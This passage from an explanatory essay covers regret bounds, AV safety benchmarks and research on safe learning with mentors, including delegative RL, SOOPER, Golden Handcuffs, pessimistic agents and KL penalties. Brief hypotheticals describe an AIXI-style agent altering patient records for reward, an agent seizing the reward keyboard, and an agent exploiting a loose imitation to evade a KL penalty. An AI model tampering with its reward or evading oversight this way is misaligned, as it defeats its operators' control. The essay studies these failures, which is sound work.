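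| System B | 20 | 30 | 50 | Fail |

System B has half as many crashes and a total regret of −50, but it fails a scenario-by-scenario test because such a test doesn't let a success in one situation make up for a crash in another. This test is stricter than a limit on total regret. It is also feasible, because the driver model is a published formula that an automated car could run to make sure it brakes at least as early and as hard as the model does.

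A total makes more sense for public health, but a defect that mostly harms motorcyclists could fail to show up in it, just as the harm to children didn't show up in the hospital's total. The UK draft addresses this problem with a principle that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

Besides its rule on preventable collisions, Regulation 157 defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manual car driven competently and carefully. This overall comparison matters because the driver models cover only three motorway scenarios. A system could pass all three and still crash more often than a competent and careful human driver for other reasons, such as failing to recognise debris on the road.

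Under these rules, engineers compare an automated car's performance with that of the reference model in simulations and tests. The car does not run a regret-minimising algorithm such as Hedge to choose among driver models and shift its weights after each cut-in, so the theorems about sublinear regret do not predict how it will drive.

### Waymo's two comparisons

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has compared its system with a model of an "ideal human driver" who never gets distracted or tired. The Department for Transport suggests that this driver may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions. This standard doesn't excuse crashes caused by a human driver looking at a phone, but it can still excuse crashes that happen too fast for a person to react. Waymo has a commercial interest in how the model sets the limit on how fast a person can react.

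Waymo's research also found that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate study of insurance claims, which used data from Waymo, covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

The department takes these figures as evidence that current automated vehicles do better than an average driver, but they don't directly show how the vehicles compare with a careful driver. If careful drivers had half as many serious-injury crashes as average drivers, an 85% reduction against the average would still be a 70% reduction against careful drivers. The results come from one company in particular American cities, so a different system in Britain could do much worse.

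### Objections to a human benchmark

Some respondents to the UK government's 2025 call for evidence argued that the careful and competent standard is too low for machines that never get tired and can react faster than people. The department replied that nobody has defined a measurable standard above careful and competent, and that a UK standard stricter than the international one would delay vehicles that could already save lives. The argument about delay is reasonable if the vehicles are safer than the drivers they replace. It is a weaker reason to keep the same standard for decades, because the minimum level of safety would stay tied to human ability while the technology improved.

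Others found the phrase too vague. The department responded by describing careful driving through behaviours that an examiner can check. It also expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as those drivers. That doesn't necessarily follow, because an automated car could pass a driving test perfectly and still make a rare mistake that no human would. The department accepts that automated vehicles may introduce different risks, and the draft includes a principle that they should operate only within the limits of their design.

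A numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, would be clearer, but the department rejected this for now because it would need far more data than small trials can provide. If careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles, an automated fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher. Crash statistics also arrive too late to help with the first decision to allow a vehicle on the road, and risk varies between types of road. These are good reasons to begin with simulations and driving tests, but they weaken as fleets grow, and the Act already requires the government to assess the vehicles' actual performance every year.

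## Is low regret enough when a mistake cannot be undone?

Low regret is not enough when a mistake cannot be undone, because regret adds up losses and a small total can still include a disaster. Suppose the hospital counts a fatal overdose as a loss of 1, and its assistant does as well as the protocol except that each dose carries an extra 0.001 chance of a fatal overdose. Over 10,000 doses, this adds only 10 to the expected loss, well below Hedge's bound of 74. But the chance of no extra deaths in those 10,000 doses is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005.

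A catastrophe is a mistake that no later good behaviour can make up for. A long run is safe only if the extra chance of a catastrophe is tiny.

| Extra chance per decision | Added expected loss over 10,000 decisions | Chance of at least one extra catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1% |

Phased Aggression keeps regret against a trusted baseline to about 1, as in the second row, so even constant regret can make a catastrophe more likely than not. To keep the extra risk to 1%, the hospital needs a tolerance of about 0.01. No learning algorithm can guarantee regret that low against the best of three policies, since the lowest possible worst-case regret is about 53.

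### An option that nobody has tried

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to high rewards forever (Heaven) and the other to low rewards forever (Hell), and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. It risks missing Heaven if it ignores an untried action, and risks ending up in Hell permanently if it tests one.

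In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) describes two environments and shows that no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both. In the first, action A earns 1 every time, but taking action B even once leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. If an algorithm chooses A first with probability p, its first action leads to the zero-reward state with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. One of these probabilities is at least ½, so over 10,000 decisions the algorithm's expected regret in that environment is at least about 5,000. Kosoy calls a state a trap if reaching it makes regret grow in proportion to time, whatever the agent does afterwards.

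Most theory rules out traps by assumption. Some researchers assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Others divide time into episodes and return the agent to the start after each one, as when a chess program begins a new game. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for very general environments under these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. This is harmless in chess but unacceptable in surgery, unless the algorithm can explore in an accurate simulation.

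### Which situations the comparison uses

Regret can also fail to reflect a catastrophe that has already happened. Suppose the hospital's assistant overuses an antibiotic, and after 1,000 patients the bacteria on the ward become resistant. From then on, every policy loses 0.5 per patient instead of 0.02.

| | First 1,000 patients | Next 9,000 patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 20 | 4,500 | 4,520 |
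| Protocol, on the assistant's ward | 20 | 4,500 | 4,520 |
| Protocol, on the ward it would have had | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Own-state regret, which evaluates the protocol in the situations the assistant reached, is 0 here. Separate-state regret uses the situations the protocol itself would have reached. It is 4,320, and it is the only one of the two measures that counts the resistant bacteria against the assistant.

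Learning theorists often use the first measure. In a version that Kosoy describes, they compare the system in each episode with a policy that acted identically in all earlier episodes and acts as well as possible in the current one. A system that ruins everything in the first episode can still have sublinear regret by this measure, because in every later episode the comparison policy starts from the same ruined state. As Plaut and colleagues note, an agent that enters Hell then counts as successful, since all actions there are equally bad.

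Separate-state regret also gives rare catastrophes much more weight. Suppose every decision after a catastrophe loses 1, and the system otherwise loses nothing. An extra 0.001 chance of catastrophe per decision then adds about 9,000 to the expected loss over 10,000 decisions, instead of 10, and no reasonable tolerance would allow it. The measure still gives little weight to catastrophes near the end of the run, because one at decision 9,950 adds only 50 to the loss. A hospital that expects to treat patients after the 10,000th would need a longer horizon.

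### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum of losses with a product. At each decision t the agent sees an input xₜ, such as a patient's condition. It then either acts or asks a mentor, a reference policy that it can consult while it runs. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do for this input and does the same. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that decision, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs therefore gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, and the regret is

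$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{mentor's action})\;-\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{agent's action}).$$

If the mentor has a 0.999999 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision and the agent has a 0.9999 chance, then the mentor has a 0.99 chance of surviving 10,000 decisions and the agent has a 0.37 chance. The agent's regret is 0.62 out of a maximum of 1.

The agent never sees a payoff, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so its only information comes from the mentor. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but low regret means little if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

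The agent also needs some way to apply what it has learned to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which means that what the mentor does in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one. For any two inputs x and x′,

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\text{mentor's action for }x)-\mu_t(x,\text{mentor's action for }x')\bigr|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where the right-hand side is the distance between the inputs times a constant L. If L is 1 and two patients are 0.001 apart, giving one of them the dose that the mentor chose for the other adds at most 0.001 to the risk. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray, where one of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a suitable measure of distance would have to treat these two spots as far apart.

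### Why occasional questions can fail

An agent that asks for help only occasionally can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of decisions, worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe.

The proof uses a mentor whose answers follow no pattern. Suppose a patient's condition is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two drugs. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and a separate coin toss decides which drug is safe in each. The wrong drug is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where the chance of catastrophe is 0.00005. The danger changes gradually, so local generalisation holds with L equal to 1.

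If the agent asks 1,000 questions about a million patients, it learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so about 450,000 patients get the wrong drug, each with an average 0.000025 risk of catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is then about 0.00001. Knowing L and the whole sequence of patients in advance wouldn't help the agent, because it still wouldn't know how the coins fell.

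The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of decisions. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section. With a million sections, each wrong guess would do so little harm that the agent would usually survive.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar cases

A safe agent is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. For example, the mentor might give the higher of two doses to everyone above a certain weight, and the agent has to learn that weight. Such a class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. For weight rules that number is 1, because no such rule gives the higher dose to only the lighter of two patients.

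Plaut and colleagues assume a finite VC dimension and limit how concentrated the inputs can be. Without that limit, an adversary could keep sending patients whose weight lies exactly where the agent is unsure. The theorem also covers classes with a finite "Littlestone dimension", which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner who is told the right answer each time. For these classes, the adversary may choose any inputs.

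For two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and give each a weight of 1.
2. At each decision, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer, as Hedge does.
3. If no such question comes up, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see what it recommends.
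4. Search the record for a similar case in which the mentor took that same action. If there is one, act.
5. Otherwise ask the mentor, do what the mentor would do, and add the case to the record.

Hedge limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the check in step 4 limits how much harm each disagreement can do. The next table gives rough figures for one-number inputs with L = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

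| Decisions | Disagreements with the mentor | Highest risk from each | Total extra risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 32 million |

The total risk falls as the horizon grows, even though the agent has more chances to make a mistake, because the designer sets the algorithm's parameters according to the horizon. An agent that has to survive a billion decisions accepts only much closer matches in step 4, so it asks more questions in total, but about a smaller share of its decisions (3% instead of 10%).

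The algorithm only needs to measure how far a new case is from the nearest recorded one, while Bayesian agents such as Ebtekar and Cohen's reason from a range of hypotheses about the world. The agent needs local generalisation or some substitute for it. If any departure from the mentor could be fatal, the agent would have to copy the mentor perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even for some classes with a finite VC dimension.

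### When actions change later situations

The 2024 model uses own-state regret, because both products are over the inputs the agent met. This regret includes the immediate risk of a catastrophe but not the harm from steering into worse situations. It also leaves out ordinary rewards, so an agent that does nothing useful could score perfectly if doing nothing is safe. Plaut and colleagues ended the paper by asking whether an agent could earn high rewards in an irreversible environment, without resets, while asking fewer and fewer questions.

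The 2025 paper shows that it can. In its model, each action affects the next state, some states may be impossible to leave, and there may be infinitely many states. The paper uses separate-state regret, which compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same start. The proof has three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

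1. **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** Take an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's action when it hears the right answer every time. Let it ask only k times in T decisions on average, at random moments, and learn only from those. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most T/k times what it would have been over k decisions with constant feedback.
2. **From predicting the mentor to avoiding catastrophe.** Add the check for similar cases. If similar means within a distance of ε, each wrong prediction now adds at most Lε to the risk.
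3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards.** Run the same algorithm in the irreversible environment. If its extra risk of catastrophe is at most R in every problem of the previous kind, its regret on rewards is at most (T + 1)R.

The third reduction works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Some of those functions measure how likely the agent is to reach the same states as the mentor. If the total extra chance of reaching a worse state is 0.01, the agent loses at most about 0.01 per decision from being in such states, and very little more from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches.

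With suitable settings, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

up to logarithms and other factors, where n is the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe a state. This is sublinear, but only just when n is large. The table shows the values for a million decisions, ignoring those factors.

| Numbers describing a state | Questions, and also regret | Share of decisions |
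|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 50 | 873,000 | 87% |

The share is so high because the mentor's answers must cover the whole space of possible states, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with n. With ten numbers per patient, the share falls to 10% only after about 10²² decisions. A real patient record contains far more than ten numbers, so the theorem proves that safe independence is possible but doesn't guarantee much in an actual hospital. Earlier work by Ortner and Ryabko has exactly the same exponent even though it assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake, so danger is not what makes the share so high.

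Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting from a set of recorded cases could greatly reduce the number of questions. The algorithm's need for perfect measurements of distance is a harder problem, since reliable detection of unfamiliar cases remains unsolved. If the agent mistakes an unusual patient for a familiar one, it won't ask, and the guarantee no longer applies.

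### An advisor that the agent can surpass

These algorithms learn to imitate the mentor, so the agent also copies the mentor's ordinary mistakes. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets the agent do better than its mentor, whom she calls an advisor. In each round the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor and watches what happens.

The advisor has to be "sane", which means two things in every state:

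- The advisor never takes an action that loses value in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
- The advisor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability of more than ε.

ε can be small, so a sane advisor can perform badly. Suppose the hospital has four possible doses for a certain kind of patient. One is fatal, and the others lose 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on average. A clinician who picks at random among the three safe doses is sane and loses 0.02 per patient. The agent can learn from her choices which doses are safe, then find out by experience which of them is best. It eventually loses only 0.01 per patient, and it never has to try the fatal dose.

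Kosoy's algorithm starts with N hypotheses, one of which has to be true. Each describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The agent already knows how much reward each state gives. It proceeds as follows:

1. Begin with equal belief in every hypothesis.
2. At the start of each interval of fixed length, pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and plan the best policy for it.
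3. Before each action, check whether the advisor would ever take that action in this state according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, so take it. If not, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities after each round, using the advisor's choice as well if the agent delegated, and discard any hypothesis whose probability becomes too low.

The agent must therefore rule out even a hypothesis it finds unlikely before taking an action that would be dangerous if the hypothesis were true.

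Kosoy discounts later rewards. If the agent effectively looks H decisions ahead, its regret against the best possible policy is of order H^(3/4), and it typically delegates on the order of H^(1/4) times. For an H of 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constants, but the constants depend heavily on N. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who takes the best action 10% of the time, the regret bound is higher than the largest possible regret until H exceeds about 30 million. The result shows that an agent can surpass its advisor without entering traps, but the bound is too loose to set a useful tolerance.

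### Can such an advisor exist?

Delegative reinforcement learning is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that treats AI alignment as part of a mathematical theory of intelligence. She looks for proofs because people may get only one chance to build a very powerful AI safely, with little room to learn from failures. If the reward reflects what people want, a bound on regret guarantees alignment to some extent. But the bound also requires a sane advisor, and probably no person would qualify.

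Kosoy (2017) already accepted in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the work, that the requirement was "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". The advisor had to be able to avoid every catastrophe, so the theory couldn't describe an AI that helps people avoid catastrophes they couldn't avoid alone. She has since said that the proof extends easily to an advisor who sometimes takes an unsafe action, but much less often than the best one.

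In a discussion of Kosoy's agenda, a critic objected that an advisor who acts sensibly alone may not do so when working with an AI. Suppose the AI hands over control partway through a plan to build a nuclear reactor. An advisor who doesn't understand reactors wouldn't know which next step is safe. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem and proposed that the advisor keep a diary, treated as part of the environment, that records the reasoning behind each action. An advisor would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it in the diary, so an AI that may only do what the advisor might do would have to write that explanation first.

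The critic replied that this amounts to requiring transparency, meaning that people can understand the AI's reasoning. Kosoy answered that transparency would at least follow from the set-up, without separate techniques. Her answer is reasonable, but it was informal and unproven. It also depends on whether the advisor can tell a correct explanation from one that is merely convincing.

Another difficulty arises when disaster may strike on any day until somebody prevents it. Every delay then loses long-run value, so a sane advisor must already know how to prevent the disaster. Kosoy later weakened this requirement by dividing states into safe and dangerous ones. The advisor has to be fully sane only in the safe states, and may lose a little long-run value with each action in the dangerous ones.

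In Kosoy's example, a plan for preventing the disaster is a series of choices between two options. The advisor recognises the right plan once it is complete but can search for it only by trial and error. A plan with 30 choices has about a billion possible versions, so disaster would almost certainly strike before the advisor found the right one. The agent has a short list of candidate plans, writes one out and delegates to the advisor to see whether the advisor carries it out. Kosoy proves that as plans get longer and disasters become rarer at a suitable rate, the agent's chance of disaster tends to zero while the advisor's tends to one. The agent succeeds because checking a plan is much easier than finding one, which is true for some dangers but not all.

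The theory also doesn't explain where the advisor's knowledge of traps comes from. Children rely on their parents, who learned from earlier generations, but the first generation had no one to learn from. Kosoy has suggested that humanity has mostly been lucky to live in an environment where it is hard for a small group to ruin everything. Human history would then resemble learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. Her critic answered that people avoid nuclear war by thinking about it, not by trial and error. Kosoy replied that earlier experience can teach people enough to recognise a danger before they reach it. She also admitted that her suggestion gives little reason for optimism about risks from AI, which people might have to handle correctly the first time.

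### Falling back on a safe policy

A system can also switch to a trusted fallback policy whenever its own plan looks too risky. The SOOPER algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this. It maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a separate penalty for unsafe behaviour below a fixed limit in every episode. The fallback is a cautious policy, obtained for example from a simulator or past data, that must stay within the limit under every model of the environment that is plausible at the start.

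Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then switches to the fallback. Suppose the budget is 10 and the estimate is 5. If the cost so far is 4, the total is 9, so SOOPER takes the action. If the cost so far is 6, the total is 11, so SOOPER follows the fallback instead. Conservative UCB, the algorithm for testing new versions of a website, applies a similar budget to lost revenue.

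SOOPER does its riskier exploration in a model of the environment that it learns from experience. In the model, an attempt ends as soon as it would trigger the fallback, and SOOPER then receives a cautious estimate of what the fallback would earn from that point. This encourages SOOPER to look for routes that earn more than the fallback without coming close to the limit. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model's predictions are uncertain. As the model improves, the pessimistic estimates fall and SOOPER needs the fallback less often.

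Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode. Under further technical conditions, its regret against the best policy that stays within the budget is sublinear in the number of episodes. Earlier methods with similar safety guarantees often ensured only that the policy was good at the end of training, and their performance during training could be arbitrarily poor.

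The experiments were encouraging:

- In five simulated tasks, the fallback had learned under conditions that differed from those of the test. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five and did at least about as well as any other method that also stayed within it.
- In a task where SOOPER had to swing up a pendulum using only small grey images, it stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible performance.
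- With a fallback that had learned only from 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task, SOOPER outperformed three other methods and stayed safe.
- On a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the fallback and kept to the limit. The fallback came from a simulator, and the result is an average over five separate training runs.

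The race car experiment is the best evidence that the method works outside a simulation, but hitting a tyre isn't a catastrophe in the sense used here. SOOPER still learns in episodes, so someone or something has to return the car to a starting position. Wendl and colleagues describe learning without resets as an open problem.

The regret budget limits an average, so a designer has to set it with rare catastrophes in mind. If a catastrophe has a loss of 1 and every other outcome has a loss of 0, a budget of 0.01 allows a 1% chance of catastrophe in each episode. Over 100 episodes, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be 63%.

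## Can a general agent be held to what its mentors would do?

In theory, a general agent can do almost as well as the best of its mentors and never be the first to cause a simple kind of catastrophe. Ebtekar and Cohen proved this in April 2026 for an agent they call Golden Handcuffs. SOOPER needs resets and Kosoy's advisor-taught agent needs a short list of hypotheses, but Golden Handcuffs needs neither. However, no computer can run it exactly, and even in a very simple world the proof guarantees nothing about its performance for roughly the first 10²⁰ steps.

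### A penalty that never comes

Golden Handcuffs is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI starts by giving simpler environments exponentially more weight. For example, an environment that takes 20 bits to describe starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. AIXI updates the weights as it observes the world, and it plans for the highest expected reward.

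AIXI does not particularly avoid novelty. If it worked in the hospital and calculated that altering the patient records would earn more reward than treating patients, it would alter the records.

Ebtekar and Cohen's remedy is to make the agent believe that it has a lot to lose. The true rewards are always between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers environments in which the reward can drop to −L, where L is a large number such as 100. It never sees a negative reward, yet it can't rule one out, especially if it does something that nobody has done before. (Golden handcuffs are pay so generous that an employee doesn't dare to leave.)

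The agent judges a plan by its value, which is a weighted average of future rewards. A reward s steps ahead counts in proportion to γˢ, so with γ = 0.99 the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead. Normally it follows the plan with the highest expected value, but two triggers hand control to a mentor:

- **Low predicted value.** If even the best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor acts instead.
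- **Random exploration.** At step t, the agent has a probability of t^(−1/3) of picking a mentor at random and letting it act for the next ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.

The low-value trigger is sensitive to small probabilities of very low reward. If the agent assigns probability p to a reward of −L forever, the expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 100, a p of 2% is enough to bring in a mentor, even if the agent otherwise expects perfect rewards.

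Exploration becomes rarer, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, the published settings give roughly these figures.

| Step | Chance of starting to explore | Length of each exploration | Share of time spent exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 460 steps | 4% |

The low-value trigger, in contrast, eventually stops for good. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which it is active is at most L/(1 − γ) times ln(1/w), where w is the agent's initial weight on the true environment. For L = 100, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻²⁰, the bound is about 139,000 steps over the agent's lifetime. Whenever the agent expects a negative reward that doesn't come, the true environment gains weight relative to the others, and its weight can't exceed 1.

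### Matching the best mentor

The capability theorem limits the agent's shortfall from its best mentor. At each step, Ebtekar and Cohen compare the value of letting a mentor take over for good with the value of letting the agent carry on. They square the shortfall, count it as zero if the agent is better, and prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\max_{\text{mentors}} V^{\text{mentor}}(h_t)-V^{\text{agent}}(h_t)\Bigr)_+^2\right]\;\text{ is at most of order }\;T^{2/3}\ln T$$

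where hₜ is everything that has happened before step t. Without the squares, the total is at most of order T^(5/6), ignoring logarithms. Both totals are sublinear.

The proof starts from the standard Bayesian result that the squared errors in the agent's predictions of its own future add up to at most ln(1/w) in expectation, however long it runs. Because a mentor might take over at any step, these predictions must also cover what would happen under each mentor. An agent that correctly predicts how well its own plan and each mentor would do won't choose a plan that does worse than the best mentor.

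The exploration rate of t^(−1/3) makes the losses from exploring and from wrong beliefs about the mentors grow equally fast. Exploring takes up about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, ignoring logarithms. If the agent explored less, it would save some of that time, but errors in its beliefs could last longer.

This is own-state regret, because hₜ is the history the agent produced. In the earlier example of resistant bacteria, the comparison counts the coming harm while the agent is still overusing the antibiotic, because a mentor who took over then could prevent it. Once the bacteria are resistant, the shortfall returns to zero. A catastrophe may therefore add only a few units to a total that the theorem allows to grow without limit, so safety needs a separate theorem.

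### How long the guarantee takes to mean anything

For a concrete case, take L = 100, three equally weighted mentors and a true environment with a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰. The published bound has five terms. Over a long run nearly all of it comes from one of them,

$$\frac{4(L+2)^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}\;T^{2/3}$$

where ε is the probability of picking a given mentor, here ⅓. This is about 5.2 million times T^(2/3), and the other terms raise it to about 5.3 million times.

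A shortfall can't exceed 1, so the sum of squared shortfalls can't exceed T whatever the agent does. The bound is lower than T only when the cube root of T exceeds 5.3 million, which takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ steps, or 4.6 million years at a million steps per second. Guaranteeing a typical shortfall of 0.1 takes a million times as long.

Some of the assumptions are generous. Twenty bits is very little for a description of the world, and with a million bits the threshold rises to about 10³⁴ steps. Increasing the panel from three mentors to ten multiplies the threshold by about 1,300, whereas the panel's size affects Hedge only through its logarithm.

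All of these figures come from a worst-case bound, so they don't predict how the agent would behave. The bound must cover a world where the agent is wrong about what its mentors would achieve and only rare explorations correct it. In an ordinary world, the agent might match its mentors far sooner. But this theorem wouldn't give a hospital a useful tolerance it could rely on.

### Why the agent is never the first

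The safety result concerns events that a short program can recognise, such as "somebody has just prescribed more than 500 mg". K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L \;\ge\; 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the optimising part of the agent never triggers E before a mentor has done so. C is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on the event.

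Suppose that nobody in the hospital has ever prescribed more than 500 mg. The agent considers many environments, including one that works exactly like the real hospital until someone prescribes a larger dose, after which every reward is −L. This environment predicts the hospital's records as well as the true one does, so the records don't reduce its weight relative to the true one. Its description is only about K(E) + C bits longer, so its weight is at least 2^(−K(E)−C) times that of the true environment. If L is large enough, even this small probability lowers the value of prescribing more than 500 mg below −1. Whenever the agent acts for itself, its best plan has a value above −1, so that plan can't include such a dose.

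One value of L covers every event up to a given complexity, including dangers nobody has thought of, so the designers never have to name the event.

Ebtekar and Cohen state the theorem in terms of stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads a history and halts exactly at its end. Vovk and Pavlovic introduced it in *Universal probability-free prediction* (2016) while studying how observations refute laws of nature. In *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (2017), Andreev, Posobin and Shen explain it with directions for a driver. "The first exit after the first bridge" is a short message however far away the bridge is, while "exit 48,213" takes longer to specify. "The last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver can't yet know that a bridge is coming. Like the first exit after the bridge, the first time something simple happens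 has low stopping complexity.

The probabilities that a program of random bits halts at each successive moment add up to less than 1. So for any given L, only a limited number of moments in a life can be likely enough stopping points for the theorem to require a mentor.

The protection weakens as an event recurs. The agent may cause the nth occurrence of E only if n log²(n + 1) exceeds L divided by 2^(K(E)+C). If L is 1,000 times the minimum, E must happen 36 times before the agent may cause it. This seems sensible for large doses that clinicians have given safely, but it is less reassuring for a harm that takes years to appear.

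Safety and performance put opposite demands on L. In the same example, with three mentors and a weight of 2⁻²⁰, they compare as follows.

| L | Largest K(E) + C covered | Steps before the performance bound means anything |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 bits | 10²⁰ |
| 1,000 | 9 bits | 10²⁶ |
| 1 million | 19 bits | 10⁴⁴ |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits | 10¹⁸⁸ |

Every extra bit doubles L and multiplies the number of steps by about 64. Since C has to cover the instructions for combining two programs, 6 bits is almost certainly too few to protect against anything. So the L of 100 that gave 10²⁰ steps was far too low to be safe.

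### An earlier agent that assumed the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) introduced the idea of using an agent's uncertainty to make it respect precedent. The agent takes possible worlds in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those worlds is best.

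| World | Probability | Value of the new drug | Value of the usual drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 30% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 8% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 0.6 |

The new drug has a higher average than the usual one, 0.79 against 0.6. But a 95% pessimistic agent considers A, B and C and uses the usual drug, because the new one could be worth only 0.1.

An agent like this would never learn much alone, so it has a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws a possible world and a possible description of the mentor, according to its beliefs. The mentor acts if it would do better in that world than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case for every plan is zero.

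Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. They also prove that the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause a given event. Their proof imagines a world in which all rewards are zero after the event, much as the later proof uses −L. The probability that the agent does cause the event first is at most

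$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where w is the true world's starting weight and c_E is the imagined world's weight relative to it. If w is 2⁻²⁰ and c_E is 2⁻¹⁰, keeping this probability below 1% requires β to be within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1. In other words, the agent must take seriously worlds to which it gives one chance in 100 billion. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control beforehand would help, because the true world would gain weight before the agent took over.

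Cohen and Hutter also argue informally, without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator types the reward into a computer, and the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number typed or the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out, since the answer would be useful. A pessimistic agent that considers both possibilities expects little reward from seizing the keyboard, because the operator would be unhappy about it.

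Their results give no rates, so the agent could take arbitrarily long to match its mentor, and they allow only one mentor. They attribute the missing rates to traps, which make regret bounds impossible in general environments. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound avoids this problem by using own-state regret.

### Why staying close to an imitation can fail

A more familiar way to hold an agent to what a person would do is to penalise it for departing from that person's policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

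$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{base})=\sum_a P_{\text{agent}}(a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{agent}}(a)}{P_{\text{base}}(a)}$$

where the base is the policy to stay close to and a ranges over the possible actions. An agent that always does what the base does one time in 1,000 pays ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the base never takes an action, the penalty for taking it is infinite.

The penalty would work well if the base were the actual clinician, but developers usually have only a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can be close to an imitation of a person without being close to the person. Suppose the clinician would never prescribe more than 500 mg. 10,000 of her prescriptions can't rule out a higher dose, so an imitator trained on them gives one a probability of one in 10,000. The imitator is still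 very close to the clinician by the usual measure. An agent that gives such a dose equally often has a penalty of zero, but its divergence from the clinician is infinite.

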